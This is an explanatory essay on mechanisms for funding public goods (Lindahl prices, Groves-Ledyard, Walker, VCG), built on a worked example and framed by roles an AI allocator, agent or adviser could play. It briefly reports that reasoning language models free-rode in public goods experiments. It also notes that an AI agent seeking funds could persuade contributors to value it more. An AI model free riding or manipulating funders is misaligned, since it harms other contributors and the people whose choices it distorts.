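# How an AI serving many people could pay for shared projects that nobody owns

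## Why shared projects go unfunded, and what an AI acting for many people must decide

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that nobody can practically stop them from using. Examples include street lighting, clean air, national defence and published science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry credits the first half of this definition to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Richard Musgrave added the second half in 1959. Technology can change whether something is a public good. Radio was one while anyone with a receiver could tune in, but stopped being one once digital broadcasters could shut out people who had not paid.

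Such goods are hard to pay for because a person who will benefit either way has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this free riding. Suppose a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 to Bob and 100 to Sally. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally, so they go without a station that both would have been glad to buy. The problem is worse in larger groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* entry quotes David Hume on two neighbours who can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, since each sees that the work stops if he backs out. But a thousand neighbours cannot agree, because each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest.

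Real people are more generous than this reasoning predicts. In a typical laboratory experiment, ten students receive €10 each and decide in private how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each student leaves with €20, but a student who alone gave nothing would leave with €28. If all the students were purely self-interested, the pot would be empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions usually come to between 40% and 60% of the best possible total. They fall as the game repeats, though never to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face. Free riding is therefore a strong but not universal tendency, and it still leaves a large funding gap.

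Governments close part of the gap with taxes. Somebody must then decide how much each project gets and who pays, and that decision depends on facts known only to the people who will be paying. In *The Economist as Social Physician*, Hammond recounts Samuelson's remark that no planner has an "omniscient calculating machine". Samuelson concluded, "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it." An AI acting for thousands of people might be able to do the calculation, but it would still need to know what each project is worth to each person, and people can hide that.

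### What a project is worth, and how much to spend on it

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) set out the standard assumptions about how people benefit from shared projects in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. Every benefit has a money equivalent, which does not depend on what the person has already paid. The benefit from one project does not depend on which other projects get money. People count only the benefit to themselves, and each extra dollar of funding adds a little less benefit than the one before. None of these assumptions is quite true (a footbridge is worth more if somebody also builds the path to it), but they make the problem tractable.

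Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi would all use a project that receives F dollars in total. The project is worth 2a√F dollars to each of them, where a is 30 for Ana, 20 for Ben and 10 for Chi. At F = 100, that is $600, $400 and $200. The decision depends on marginal value, which is how much one more dollar of funding is worth to a person. This is the derivative of 2a√F, or a/√F, so at F = 100 one more dollar is worth $3 to Ana, $2 to Ben and $1 to Chi.

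All three enjoy the same extra dollar, so their marginal values add up. One dollar of cost brings six dollars of benefit, and the group should keep spending. It should stop when the sum has fallen to exactly one dollar:

30/√F + 20/√F + 10/√F = 1, so √F = 60 and F = 3,600.

This is the Samuelson condition, the rule of funding a public good up to the point where everyone's marginal values add up to the cost of one more unit. At 3,600 the project is worth $7,200 to the three together, which leaves a surplus of $3,600 after the cost. No other level of funding leaves a larger surplus, and in that sense 3,600 is efficient.

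"Efficient" here means only that total money value minus cost is as large as possible, and money values depend on how much money people have. Ana's a may be 30 because the project matters most to her, or only because she is the richest of the three. If she had been as poor as Chi, with the same need for the project, her a might have been 10, and the "efficient" level would have dropped to 1,600. Adding up money values therefore favours the rich unless everyone has similar means. Buterin and colleagues say openly that they aim at dollar value and assume that some other process has already distributed resources fairly. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for letting communities fund and govern AI agents, also warns that willingness to contribute is not welfare, and adds that somebody has to settle whose preferences count before any funding rule can start.

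### Giving and voting

Left to themselves, the three give far too little. Ana gives until one more dollar of funding is worth only a dollar to her, which happens when 30/√F = 1, or F = 900. At that level, another dollar is worth 67 cents to Ben and 33 cents to Chi, so neither gives anything. If Ben did give, Ana would cut her own gift by the same amount and the total would stay at 900. Only the person who gains most from extra funding has any influence on the total, as Buterin and colleagues show for the general case. Yet at 900, one more dollar would bring the group two dollars of benefit.

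| | Net gain if F = 900 and Ana pays it all | Net gain if F = 3,600 and all pay equally |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 900 | 2,400 |
| Ben | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Chi | 600 | 0 |
| Total | 2,700 | 3,600 |

Ana, who wants the project most, ends up with less than Ben when she pays for it alone. In the right-hand column, the group as a whole gains 900, but Chi loses 600 compared with letting Ana pay. Ana could compensate Chi and still be well ahead, but the definition of efficiency doesn't require her to.

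The size of the shortfall depends on how fast benefits tail off. The lecture note *Examples of public goods decision processes, given logarithmic valuation* (2011) makes the same comparison with a flatter, logarithmic curve, on which Ana alone would provide half of the efficient amount instead of a quarter. With a hundred identical people, voluntary giving would produce a hundredth of the efficient amount on the logarithmic curve and a ten-thousandth on the square-root curve.

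Majority voting does better, though not reliably. If the three vote on the level of funding and split the cost equally, each wants spending to continue until their own marginal value falls to a third of a dollar, which means 8,100 for Ana, 3,600 for Ben and 900 for Chi. Ben's proposal beats either of the others in a two-way vote. It matches the efficient level only by luck, because the vote depends on the median a and the efficient level depends on the mean, and both are 20 in this group. If Ana's a were 60, the vote would still yield 3,600, although the efficient level would be 8,100. If Ana's a were 30 again and Chi's were zero, the vote would still yield 3,600, but the efficient level would be 2,500, and Chi would pay 1,200 for something worthless to Chi.

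The economist H.R. Bowen proved that majority voting is efficient when everyone pays an equal share of the tax and the values people place on a project are spread symmetrically around the median. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* notes that such symmetry is unlikely in a community where the distribution of income is lopsided. Projects that matter a great deal to a few people fare worst under majority voting, since the median voter may want none of them.

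### Tests for a funding rule

If people vote by each naming a level and the middle one wins, nobody gains by lying, which is an advantage these figures do not show. Ana would change nothing by naming 20,000 instead of 8,100, and naming less than 3,600 would only move the result further from what she wants. A rule is *incentive compatible* when honest reporting is each person's best choice. This rule is incentive compatible in the strong, *dominant-strategy* sense, because honesty is best whatever the others do.

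Under a rule that sounds more sensible, the calculation is correct but people can gain by supplying false inputs. An allocator (whoever or whatever decides how much each project gets and who pays) asks all three for their a, funds the level that would be efficient if the answers were true, and splits the bill equally. Honest answers give 3,600. Ana would prefer 8,100 because she pays only a third of the cost. If the other two answer honestly, she can get it by reporting 60, which raises her net gain from 2,400 to 2,700. If Chi is the only one to misreport, Chi does better by reporting zero. Funding then drops to 2,500, Chi's bill drops from 1,200 to 833, and Chi's net gain rises from zero to 167.

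A weaker form of incentive compatibility, called *Bayesian*, requires only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given what they believe about the others and assuming the others are honest too. It is easier to achieve but breaks down more easily, because someone who learns more about the other reports may find a lie that benefits them.

*Budget balance* means that what people pay equals what the projects cost, with no outside subsidy or surplus. Both of the rules just described satisfy it. *Individual rationality* means that nobody ends up worse off than if they had stayed out. Whether a rule satisfies this depends on what happens when someone stays out. Chi breaks even on an equal share of 3,600 if the alternative is no project at all, but would much rather stay out if Ana would then pay for 900 by herself.

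The remaining tests concern collusion and Sybil attacks. In *collusion*, several participants coordinate their reports or contributions to gain at others' expense. In a *Sybil attack*, one person poses as several participants. If a vote counts accounts instead of people, whoever opens the most accounts will win. Much of the theory sets Sybil attacks aside. Buterin and colleagues, for example, assume that the organiser can tell every citizen apart.

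Each of the three best-known proposals has a different trade-off. Lindahl prices charge people in proportion to what a project is worth to them, the VCG mechanism charges them for the effect their reported value has on others, and quadratic funding subsidises many small contributions.

### Three jobs an AI could do

An AI could be the single allocator for everyone. It would see all the reports, and perhaps how people behave, and would spend common money from dues, taxes or a sponsor's grant. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) describes an AI planner that divided a common pool among human players, who could pay some of their share back or keep it. The planner raised the players' total gains more than simpler rules did, by matching its generosity to what the pool held and temporarily giving less to players who kept too much. The result is encouraging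 about incentives, but an AI can't count what a project is worth to Chi the way the planner could count gains in that game.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, sees that gap as a reason to reject central allocation altogether. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he argues that no planner can hold the local knowledge of millions of people, and proposes giving each person an AI agent that learns their preferences and bargains with everyone else's agents. Willingness to pay would settle commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes would settle questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also envisages AI agents as "our faithful representatives". Such an agent learns about and acts for one person, its principal, and spends that person's money.

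However, an agent knows only what its principal reveals. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people whose agents each start from a guess about the average person and move towards their principal's real preference as the principal discloses more. Disclosure takes effort, and the group's decision is the average of what the two agents express. When both people differ from the average person in the same direction, one tends to disclose less and rely on the other's disclosure. When they differ in opposite directions, both disclose more, each to stop the other from pulling the decision away. So people represented by agents can still free ride, by withholding information instead of money. The model covers only two people whose preferences vary along one dimension, and how strong the effect would be in practice is an open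 question.

Representing people faithfully raises a harder problem. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that a good representative should lead to outcomes worth the same, on average, as if the person had taken part, even if it doesn't copy their every word. They trained language models to represent members of small British groups who were drafting joint statements on political questions, and found the approach feasible. Those members didn't have to pay for what their group decided, as people funding a shared project would. By the same standard, an agent that represents Chi perfectly in a funding decision will understate Chi's interest in the project whenever Chi would have.

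The evidence on how agents behave with shared money is mixed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which people cooperated more in public goods games when they acted through an artificial delegate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had language models play such games and found that the models built to reason at length became free riders. The two findings are compatible because the delegates acted on people's choices, whereas the language models made their own.

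Cheaper bargaining doesn't remove the problem either. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically lower the cost of finding partners and striking deals, and Krier builds on the same hope. Suppose bargaining costs nothing, and the agents of Ana, Ben and Chi discuss a contract under which each person pays in proportion to benefit. Chi would pay $600 of the $3,600, for a net gain of $600. If Chi's agent declines, Ana and Ben still find it worthwhile to spend $2,500 between them, and Chi gets $1,000 of benefit without paying. Because $1,000 is more than $600, an agent loyal to Chi declines. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) reaches a similar view about far more capable systems. It started from the expectation that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts work, but came to the view that free riding is "surprisingly difficult" to get around.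 Personal agents still need a common rule that makes honesty and participation worthwhile.

An AI could also take the more modest role of evaluating projects and advising human funders. It can know a lot about the projects, including their track records, their costs and what experts have said about similar ones, but it can't directly observe what each beneficiary would pay. The money belongs to the funders, who remain free to ignore the advice. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has described one version, which is to "distil" a slow and expensive process of human judgement into something that applies the same judgement cheaply to many cases (BlockTempo, 2025).

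An adviser that talks to funders can also change what they want. *Resourced Authority* examines the extreme case, in which the project seeking money is itself an AI agent and can persuade the people whose contributions decide its budget. Standard theory treats Ana's 30 as fixed, so it doesn't cover a project that can persuade her to raise it to 40.

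## Lindahl prices: paying in proportion to what a project is worth to you

When Ana, Ben and Chi split the cost of the efficient project equally, Chi pays $1,200 for something worth $1,200 to Chi, and so gains nothing. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that the state should not make people pay for things that do them no good, and that public spending should need nearly unanimous approval. But people who value a project very differently are unlikely to agree unanimously on equal bills. In 1919 Wicksell's student Erik Lindahl suggested charging each person a different price.

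### Different prices for the same thing

People buying bread all face the same price and choose different amounts, but everyone gets the same amount of a public good, so Lindahl let the price vary from person to person. *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) gives the modern definition. Each person pays a fixed share of the cost of every unit, and the shares add up to the whole cost. Each person takes their share as given and names the level of funding they would choose at that price. If everyone names the same level, the shares are Lindahl prices and the result is a *Lindahl equilibrium*.

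With equal shares, Ana wants far more than Ben does, and Chi far less. Raising Ana's share and lowering Chi's brings them together. Someone who pays a share s of each dollar wants funding to grow until their marginal value, a/√F, has fallen to s, which happens when √F = a/s. With shares of 1/2 for Ana, 1/3 for Ben and 1/6 for Chi,

30 ÷ 1/2 = 20 ÷ 1/3 = 10 ÷ 1/6 = 60,

so all three choose F = 3,600. Ana pays 1,800, Ben 1,200 and Chi 600. The payments cover the cost exactly.

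The level is also efficient, and not by luck, as it was under majority voting. Each person's share equals their marginal value and the shares add up to one dollar, so the marginal values do too, which is the Samuelson condition. The project is worth 3,600 to Ana, 2,400 to Ben and 1,200 to Chi, so each of them pays half of what it is worth to them and keeps the other half. (The exact half is a result of the square-root curve.)

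Lindahl prices leave more of the cost split undecided when a group can only accept or reject a project. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2025), in *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship*, give the example of a paper that costs 4 to write and is worth 3 to Paul and 2 to William. Paul can pay anything from 2 to 3, with William paying the rest, between 1 and 2. Both want the paper at any of these prices, but they still have to decide how to split the cost. The lowest price in each person's range is also what they would pay under the VCG mechanism.

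### Why no group would do better alone

An outcome is in the *core* if no group could make its members better off by leaving with its own money and funding a project for itself. Foley proved in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* (1970) that, under mild conditions, a Lindahl equilibrium exists and is in the core.

The example passes this test. If Ana and Ben left together, they would spend 2,500 and gain a total of 2,500, instead of the 3,000 they gain under Lindahl prices. Ana and Chi would gain 1,600 instead of 2,400, and Ben and Chi would gain 900 instead of 1,800. Each of the three would also do worse alone. Splitting the 3,600 cost equally fails the test because Chi would gain nothing, but could gain 100 by leaving and spending 100 on a small project.

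However, the test assumes that people who leave get no benefit from what the others build. That is reasonable for a village that breaks away and loses the use of the town's swimming pool, but not for clean air, because Chi would still breathe the air that Ana and Ben paid to clean. A standard objection, which Delacrétaz and colleagues repeat, is that Lindahl prices work only if somebody can exclude those who don't pay. The core property can also fail if a group can harm outsiders. Bergstrom and Rader, in *An economic approach to social choice*, give an example in which no Lindahl equilibrium is in the core, and show that the property holds if the harm that groups can do is suitably limited.

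Many other divisions of the cost are also in the core. Chi could pay anything from 100 to 1,100 without giving any group a reason to leave, as long as Ana and Ben divided the rest suitably. In an ordinary market, such a range narrows towards the market price as more traders join, but with public goods it may not. So even if personal AI agents could bargain without effort or expense, and nobody tried to free ride, they might not reach Lindahl prices.

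The core property has made Lindahl's idea attractive to people who design participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how a city spends part of its budget. In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016), nobody pays the personal prices. They are used only to find a division of the budget that no group of voters would have reason to reject. (A related method divides a fixed pot to maximise the product of everyone's benefits.) Foley's proof shows that such a division exists but gives no practical way to calculate it. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) quotes researchers who wrote in 2020 that they still did not know how to do so efficiently, then offers its own method.

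### Paying by benefit when some people are richer

Lindahl prices are defended as a fair way to share costs because they make a public project resemble an ordinary purchase. People who get more out of it pay more, nobody ends up worse off, and everyone agrees on how large it should be. The rule can also compensate people who would prefer less of the project. In an experiment by Van Essen and colleagues, the efficient level was 9 units, but one of the three participants preferred 8. That person's Lindahl price was minus 2 per unit, so they would have received 18 at the efficient level.

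Benefit here again means willingness to pay, which rises with wealth. When the rich want a project most, Lindahl prices charge them more, and many people would welcome that. But the prices can also charge poorer people more, as with a free clinic. Ana has private insurance and little use for the clinic, while Chi has no insurance and would give up a great deal to have it nearby. If Chi's *a* were 30 and Ana's were 10, Chi would pay 1,800 and Ana 600.

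Lindahl prices cannot correct for this. The lecture slides *Public goods Part One* (2015) point out that redistributing starting wealth produces a different Lindahl equilibrium that is also efficient, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer either one. For his argument, Wicksell assumed that the distribution of income was already just.

### Why honesty doesn't pay

So far we have assumed that the allocator knows everyone's a. If it has to ask people for these values, it can fund the level that would be efficient if the answers were true, and charge each person a share equal to their reported marginal value. Paul Samuelson pointed out the flaw in 1954: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals".

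Suppose one person reports r and the others' reports add up to S. The allocator funds (r + S)² and charges that person r(r + S). The project is really worth 2a(r + S) to them, so their net gain is

(2a − r)(r + S).

This is largest when r = a − S/2, or when r = 0 if that formula gives a negative number. Reporting a higher value increases the funding a little, but it also raises the person's price on every dollar, including those the group would have spent anyway.

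If Ana and Ben are honest, S is 50 for Chi, and Chi's best report is zero. Funding then drops to 2,500, Chi pays nothing, and Chi's net gain rises from 600 to 1,000. If Ben and Chi are honest, Ana does best by reporting 15 instead of 30. Her bill drops from 1,800 to 675, and her net gain rises from 1,800 to 2,025. If Ana and Chi are honest, Ben also does best by reporting zero.

But they can't all count on the others being honest. If each person chooses the best report given what the other two actually report, Ana reports about 26.7, Ben 6.7 and Chi zero.

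| | Payment if all are honest | Net gain if all are honest | Best false report | Payment if all misreport | Net gain if all misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,800 | 1,800 | 26.7 | 889 | 1,111 |
| Ben | 1,200 | 1,200 | 6.7 | 222 | 1,111 |
| Chi | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 667 |
| Total | 3,600 | 3,600 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 2,889 |

Funding falls to about 1,111, less than a third of the efficient level and not much more than the 900 that Ana would have given voluntarily. Chi is slightly better off than if everyone had been honest, so Chi would not want to join a pact to tell the truth. Larger groups do worse. With a hundred identical people, this rule would produce about 0.04% of the efficient amount, compared with 0.01% under voluntary giving.

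Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, show that the problem is general. Honest reports would lead to a Lindahl equilibrium, but self-interested people all misreport, and the group spends too little. A tax office or an AI therefore needs a different way to turn reports into bills, unless it can work out what a project is worth to people without asking them.

### Repairs that work in equilibrium

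Groves and Ledyard proposed such a rule, to be run by a government that, they wrote, "could be thought of as a computer". They aimed for efficiency in *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. They did not try to make honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do, since Hurwicz had proved that no rule can always combine that with efficiency and a balanced budget.

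Under their rule, each person names an amount to add to the total or subtract from it, and the allocator funds the sum. Everyone pays a fixed share of the cost, such as an equal share, plus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between their request and the average of the others' requests. They also get a rebate that is larger the more the others' requests differ from one another, so nobody can affect their own rebate. With at least three people, the penalties and rebates cancel out and the budget balances, whatever anyone requests.

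The penalty changes the price each person pays for one more dollar of spending. Ana, Ben and Chi each pay a third of a dollar, plus an amount proportional to how far their request is above the group average, or minus an amount proportional to how far it is below. The differences from the average add up to zero, so the three prices always add up to one dollar. Each person adjusts their request until their price equals their marginal value, and the total is then efficient.

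Suppose the designer sets the penalty so that requesting 600 more than the average raises a person's price by a sixth of a dollar. In equilibrium, Ana requests 1,800, Ben 1,200 and Chi 600, for a total of 3,600. Their marginal prices are exactly the Lindahl prices. But after penalties and rebates, Ana pays 1,250 in total, Ben 1,100 and Chi 1,250. Chi pays 50 more than the project is worth to Chi. A heavier penalty would shrink this loss but would not eliminate it.

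The damage can be much worse when one person has unusual tastes. Groves and Ledyard describe a population in which everyone is identical except one person. The others get rebates and that person gets none, so the others may unintentionally bankrupt that person if they want to spend nearly all their income on public projects. In a later paper, Groves and Ledyard noted that a Lindahl equilibrium, by contrast, never leaves anyone worse off than at the start.

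Two later rules produce the Lindahl payments themselves in Nash equilibrium. Hurwicz published one in *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979), and Walker published the other in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations* (1981). In Walker's rule, the allocator arranges people in a circle, asks each for a request and funds the sum. Each person's price is an equal share of the cost plus a multiple of the difference between two other people's requests, so people can't lower their own price by asking for less. The differences cancel out around the circle, so this budget always balances too.

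If a difference of 600 again changes a price by 1/6, the equilibrium requests are 1,400 from Ana, 800 from Ben and 1,400 from Chi. Their prices are then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and they pay 1,800, 1,200 and 600, the same as under Lindahl's scheme. Everyone gains, and the level is efficient.

But these requests have little to do with how much each person wants the project, and nobody could work out their own without knowing the other two. People would have to find them by trial and error, which tends to make things worse under Walker's rule. Suppose five people face the right prices but the total is 100 too high. Each cuts their request by 100 to correct it, so the total falls by 500 and is now 400 too low. Each then adds 400, and the total is 1,600 too high. A large enough penalty in the Groves-Ledyard rule prevents these swings by charging people more the further their requests are from the others'.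 How large it must be depends on how quickly people's added benefit shrinks as the project grows, which the designer may not know.

### What happened in the laboratory

In *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, Healy (2005) compared five rules in experiments with undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology. Healy ran four sessions for each rule, and in each session a group of five students played fifty rounds together. Each student knew what the public good was worth to them but not to the others. An on-screen calculator let them try out combinations of requests before choosing. Each unit of the good cost 100, and the efficient level was about 4.8 units.

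Under one simple rule, voluntary giving, the students funded too little, as theory predicts. Under the other, each student named an amount to add and all five split the bill equally. They funded too much, because each paid only a fifth of the cost of any increase.

The Groves-Ledyard rule settled close to its equilibrium, with a penalty more than three times as large as one that theory showed to be sufficient for stability. Its average level was statistically indistinguishable from the efficient one in 35 of the 50 rounds. The same was true of Walker's rule, but its level swung widely around the average and never settled. If the students had kept their money, they would have had 71% of the highest possible total. Under Walker's rule, they did not do significantly better than that in 38 of the 50 rounds, and they did significantly worse in four. In theory, Walker's rule was the only one of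 the efficient rules that guaranteed everyone at least as much as they started with.

The VCG mechanism did best. Its average funding level was indistinguishable from the efficient one in 43 rounds, even though only 54% of reports were completely honest and the five students were never all completely honest in the same round. Many of the false reports did no harm because they led to the same funding level as the truth would have. The values used in the experiment somewhat favored VCG. It usually collects more than the project costs, and Healy counted the excess as waste, but with these values the waste would have been less than 1% if everyone had been honest.

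Healy found that the students' behaviour fitted well with a simple habit of choosing whatever would have been best against the others' average requests over the previous five rounds. This habit leads towards equilibrium under the Groves-Ledyard rule and away from it under Walker's. Chen and Tang (1998), in *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, had already found that the Groves-Ledyard rule was more efficient than Walker's. They concluded that a rule can have good incentives, a balanced budget and willing participants in theory but fail to achieve them when real people have to learn how to play. AI agents could play fifty rounds almost instantly, but if they learned in the same way, they would just move away from equilibrium faster under Walker's rule.

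Other economists tried to make Lindahl payments stable. Under a rule that Kim published in 1993, people also predict the total and pay a penalty if they are wrong. Yan Chen's 2002 version can also charge people for the others' errors, which in theory makes it stable under many kinds of learning. Van Essen and colleagues, including Walker, tested both rules against Walker's. Nine groups of three students used each rule for 40 rounds. The table gives averages over the last 20 rounds, with money in experimental dollars.

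| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible surplus, before any budget gap | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Participants worse off than with no project | about 30% | about 5% | about 40% |
| Gap between money collected and cost | 0 | 48 | 971 |
| Distance of each payment from the Lindahl payment | 97 | 30 | 408 |

Chen's rule brought requests closest to equilibrium, as intended, but with very large taxes and subsidies. The project could have produced a surplus of at most 243, and the average gap in the rule's budget was four times that. Lowering the penalties as far as the theory allowed barely helped. Kim's rule was clearly the best of the three, but its payments still missed the correct values of 36, −18 and 90 by an average of 30.

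*A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods* (Van Essen and Walker, 2015) describes a rule that protects people while they are still learning, which might make some of these failures matter less. Each person proposes a quantity and a price, much as a buyer in a market would. People who propose only what they would be content to see carried out can't end up worse off than with no project, whatever the others do. The Lindahl outcome is the only equilibrium that no group of participants would want to abandon together. But there are many other equilibria, including some in which participants fund nothing and no one can fix that by changing only their own proposal.

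## The VCG mechanism: paying for the effect of your report on others

Under Lindahl's rule, people have a reason to lie because their own reports set the prices they pay. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described an auction that removes this incentive by having the highest bidder win but pay the second-highest bid. Bidders who offer more than the item is worth to them risk paying more than that, and those who offer less risk losing an item they could have bought for less than it is worth to them, so they do best by bidding its true value. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) extended the idea to group decisions, and the general rule is named after all three.

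### The rule, and why honesty is best

*Mechanisms to Fund Open Source*, an essay on paying for free software, breaks the VCG mechanism into three steps, which come to this:

1. Everyone reports what the project would be worth to them at every level of funding.
2. The allocator funds the level at which total reported value minus cost is largest.
3. For each person, the allocator compares how well the others could have done without that person's report with how well they do now, and charges the person the difference.

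In symbols, let V(F) be what funding of F is worth to everyone else, according to their own reports, and let F* be the level that the allocator funds. The person pays

max over F of [V(F) − F] − [V(F*) − F*].

Honesty is a dominant strategy, and the proof takes only a few lines. The person's net gain is their true value at F* minus this payment, or

[own true value at F* + V(F*) − F*] − max over F of [V(F) − F].

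The part after the minus sign depends only on the others' reports, so the person can't change it. The part before it is the surplus of the whole group, which the allocator maximizes if the person reports honestly. A lie can only lead the allocator to choose a level that is no better for the person, and usually worse. This holds even if the others lie and the person knows nothing about them.

Because Ana, Ben and Chi have square-root curves, each person needs to report only their a. Someone who reports r when the others' reports add up to S pays r², instead of the r(r + S) that Lindahl's rule would charge. The person's net gain is 2a(S + r) − r², which is largest when r = a, whatever S is. Reporting d too high or too low lowers that gain by d² dollars.

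### Too little money, or too much

If Ana's report didn't count, Ben and Chi would do best with a project costing 900, which would leave them a surplus of 900. With her report, the allocator spends 3,600. That project is worth 3,600 to Ben and Chi, so after subtracting the cost they have no surplus. Ana therefore pays the 900 they lose. By the same reasoning, Ben pays 400 and Chi pays 100. Each payment equals what that person would have spent on the project alone.

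Everyone gains far more than they pay, but the payments total only 1,400, so the other 2,200 has to come from somebody else. The gap widens as the group grows. With a hundred identical people, the payments would cover 1% of the cost.

Clarke's version avoids the shortfall by starting from fixed cost shares. Suppose each of the three owes a third of whatever the allocator spends, and the allocator applies step 3 to what people gain after paying their shares. Without Chi's report, Ana and Ben would choose 5,625 and gain 3,750 between them. Chi's report lowers spending to 3,600, which reduces their combined gain to 3,600, so Chi pays the difference of 150 as a *Clarke tax* on top of the 1,200 share. Ana also pays a tax of 150, because her report raises spending from the 2,025 that Ben and Chi would choose. Ben pays no tax, since Ana and Chi would choose 3,600 without him.

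| | Value of the project | Payment without cost shares | Net gain | Payment with equal shares and Clarke tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3,600 | 900 | 2,700 | 1,350 | 2,250 |
| Ben | 2,400 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Chi | 1,200 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,350 | −150 |
| Total | 7,200 | 1,400 | 5,800 | 3,900 | 3,300 |
| Money collected minus cost | | −2,200 | | +300 | |

When the group split the bill, Ana gained by falsely reporting 60 and Chi by falsely reporting zero. Under the VCG mechanism, the same lies would cost Ana 900 and Chi 100. But the allocator collects 300 more than the project costs, and Chi ends up 150 worse off than with no project.

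### Why only these formulas work

Each person's two bills differ by an amount that doesn't depend on their own report. With equal shares, Ana pays her 900 plus 450, which is half the square of the others' total. A Groves rule is any rule that charges people for their effect on others in this way, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that every efficient rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy is equivalent to a Groves rule. *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011) starts from this result.

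If two of Ana's possible reports lead to the same level of funding, they must cost her the same, or she would always choose the cheaper one. So her bill can depend only on the level of funding and on what the others report. Suppose that raising the level from 2,500 to 3,600 would leave the others worse off by some amount, after counting the extra cost. If Ana's bill rose by less than that amount, she might exaggerate to get an increase that was bad for the group, and if it rose by more, she might hide her interest in an increase that was good for the group. Her bill must therefore rise by exactly what the others lose. According to Delacrétaz and colleagues, Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that this result also holds for narrower sets of possible values, as long as the sets are smoothly connected.

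An allocator that insists on efficiency and honesty can therefore adjust only the added amounts.

### Giving back the leftover money

Returning the leftover $300 in equal shares would give Chi a reason to increase the total taxes collected. By reporting 2.5 instead of 10, Chi would raise that total from $300 to $581 and gain $37.50. Giving the money to outsiders keeps truthful reporting in everyone's interest, but the group loses the money.

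In 2006 the computer scientist Ruggiero Cavallo proposed a way to return part of it safely. For each person, the allocator holds the others' reports fixed and finds the smallest total tax that any report from this person could produce. The person gets back that minimum divided by the number of people. Their own report can't affect the rebate, and the rebates never add up to more than the taxes. Ana's minimum is 75, which would occur if she reported 15, so she gets back 25. Ben gets back 100 and Chi 25. Half of the leftover money returns to the group, and Chi's loss falls to 125.

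In this example the allocator can do even better, because it knows that all three curves have the same shape. Doubling Cavallo's rebates returns the whole leftover, whatever the three people report. Ana then pays 1,300, Ben 1,000 and Chi 1,300. The budget balances, the level is efficient and honesty is still a dominant strategy. But Chi still loses 100. If Chi's a were zero, the project would be worth nothing to Chi, who would still have to pay 1,200 towards it.

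This trick already fails for two people. Suppose only Ana and Ben share a project, and their honest reports are 30 and 20. Before the added amounts, each pays the square of their own report, which brings in 900 + 400 = 1,300. The project costs (30 + 20)² = 2,500, so the added amounts must total 1,200. In general, they must total twice the product of the two reports, which is zero whenever either report is zero. Ana's added amount can depend only on Ben's report, and Ben's only on Ana's. If Ana's report changes from 0 to 30 while Ben's is zero, her added amount stays the same and the total must stay at zero, so Ben's added amount can't change either. By the same reasoning, Ana's added amount can't change when Ben's report goes from 0 to 20. The two amounts therefore still total zero when both report honestly, and the budget is 1,200 short.

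Larger groups have the same problem if the allocator can't rule out any shape of curve. Green and Laffont showed that no Groves rule then balances the budget in every case. Cavallo's rebates also fall to zero. Ana could conceivably report an overwhelming wish for exactly the level that Ben and Chi would choose without her. Nobody's report would then change the outcome, so nobody would pay any tax, and the minimum on which her rebate depends would be zero.

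Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer later looked for the rebates that return the largest guaranteed fraction of the money in auctions of identical items. That fraction rises quickly towards the whole amount as more bidders join. Public projects have less of the structure that makes this possible.

The leftover money matters less in a large group. Suppose there were a hundred people like Ana, a hundred like Ben and a hundred like Chi, all owing equal shares. The efficient project would cost $36 million, and the Clarke taxes would total about $20,000, because one person in 300 has little effect on the outcome and so pays little tax. The cost shares are a much larger burden, since each person would owe $120,000, including anyone who didn't want the project.

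### Balancing the budget on average

In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, found a way to balance the budget exactly by accepting the weaker, Bayesian kind of honesty. The allocator charges each person their expected tax, given common beliefs about the others, rather than the tax implied by the others' actual reports. Because each charge depends only on the payer's own report, the allocator can give the money to the other people without affecting their incentives.

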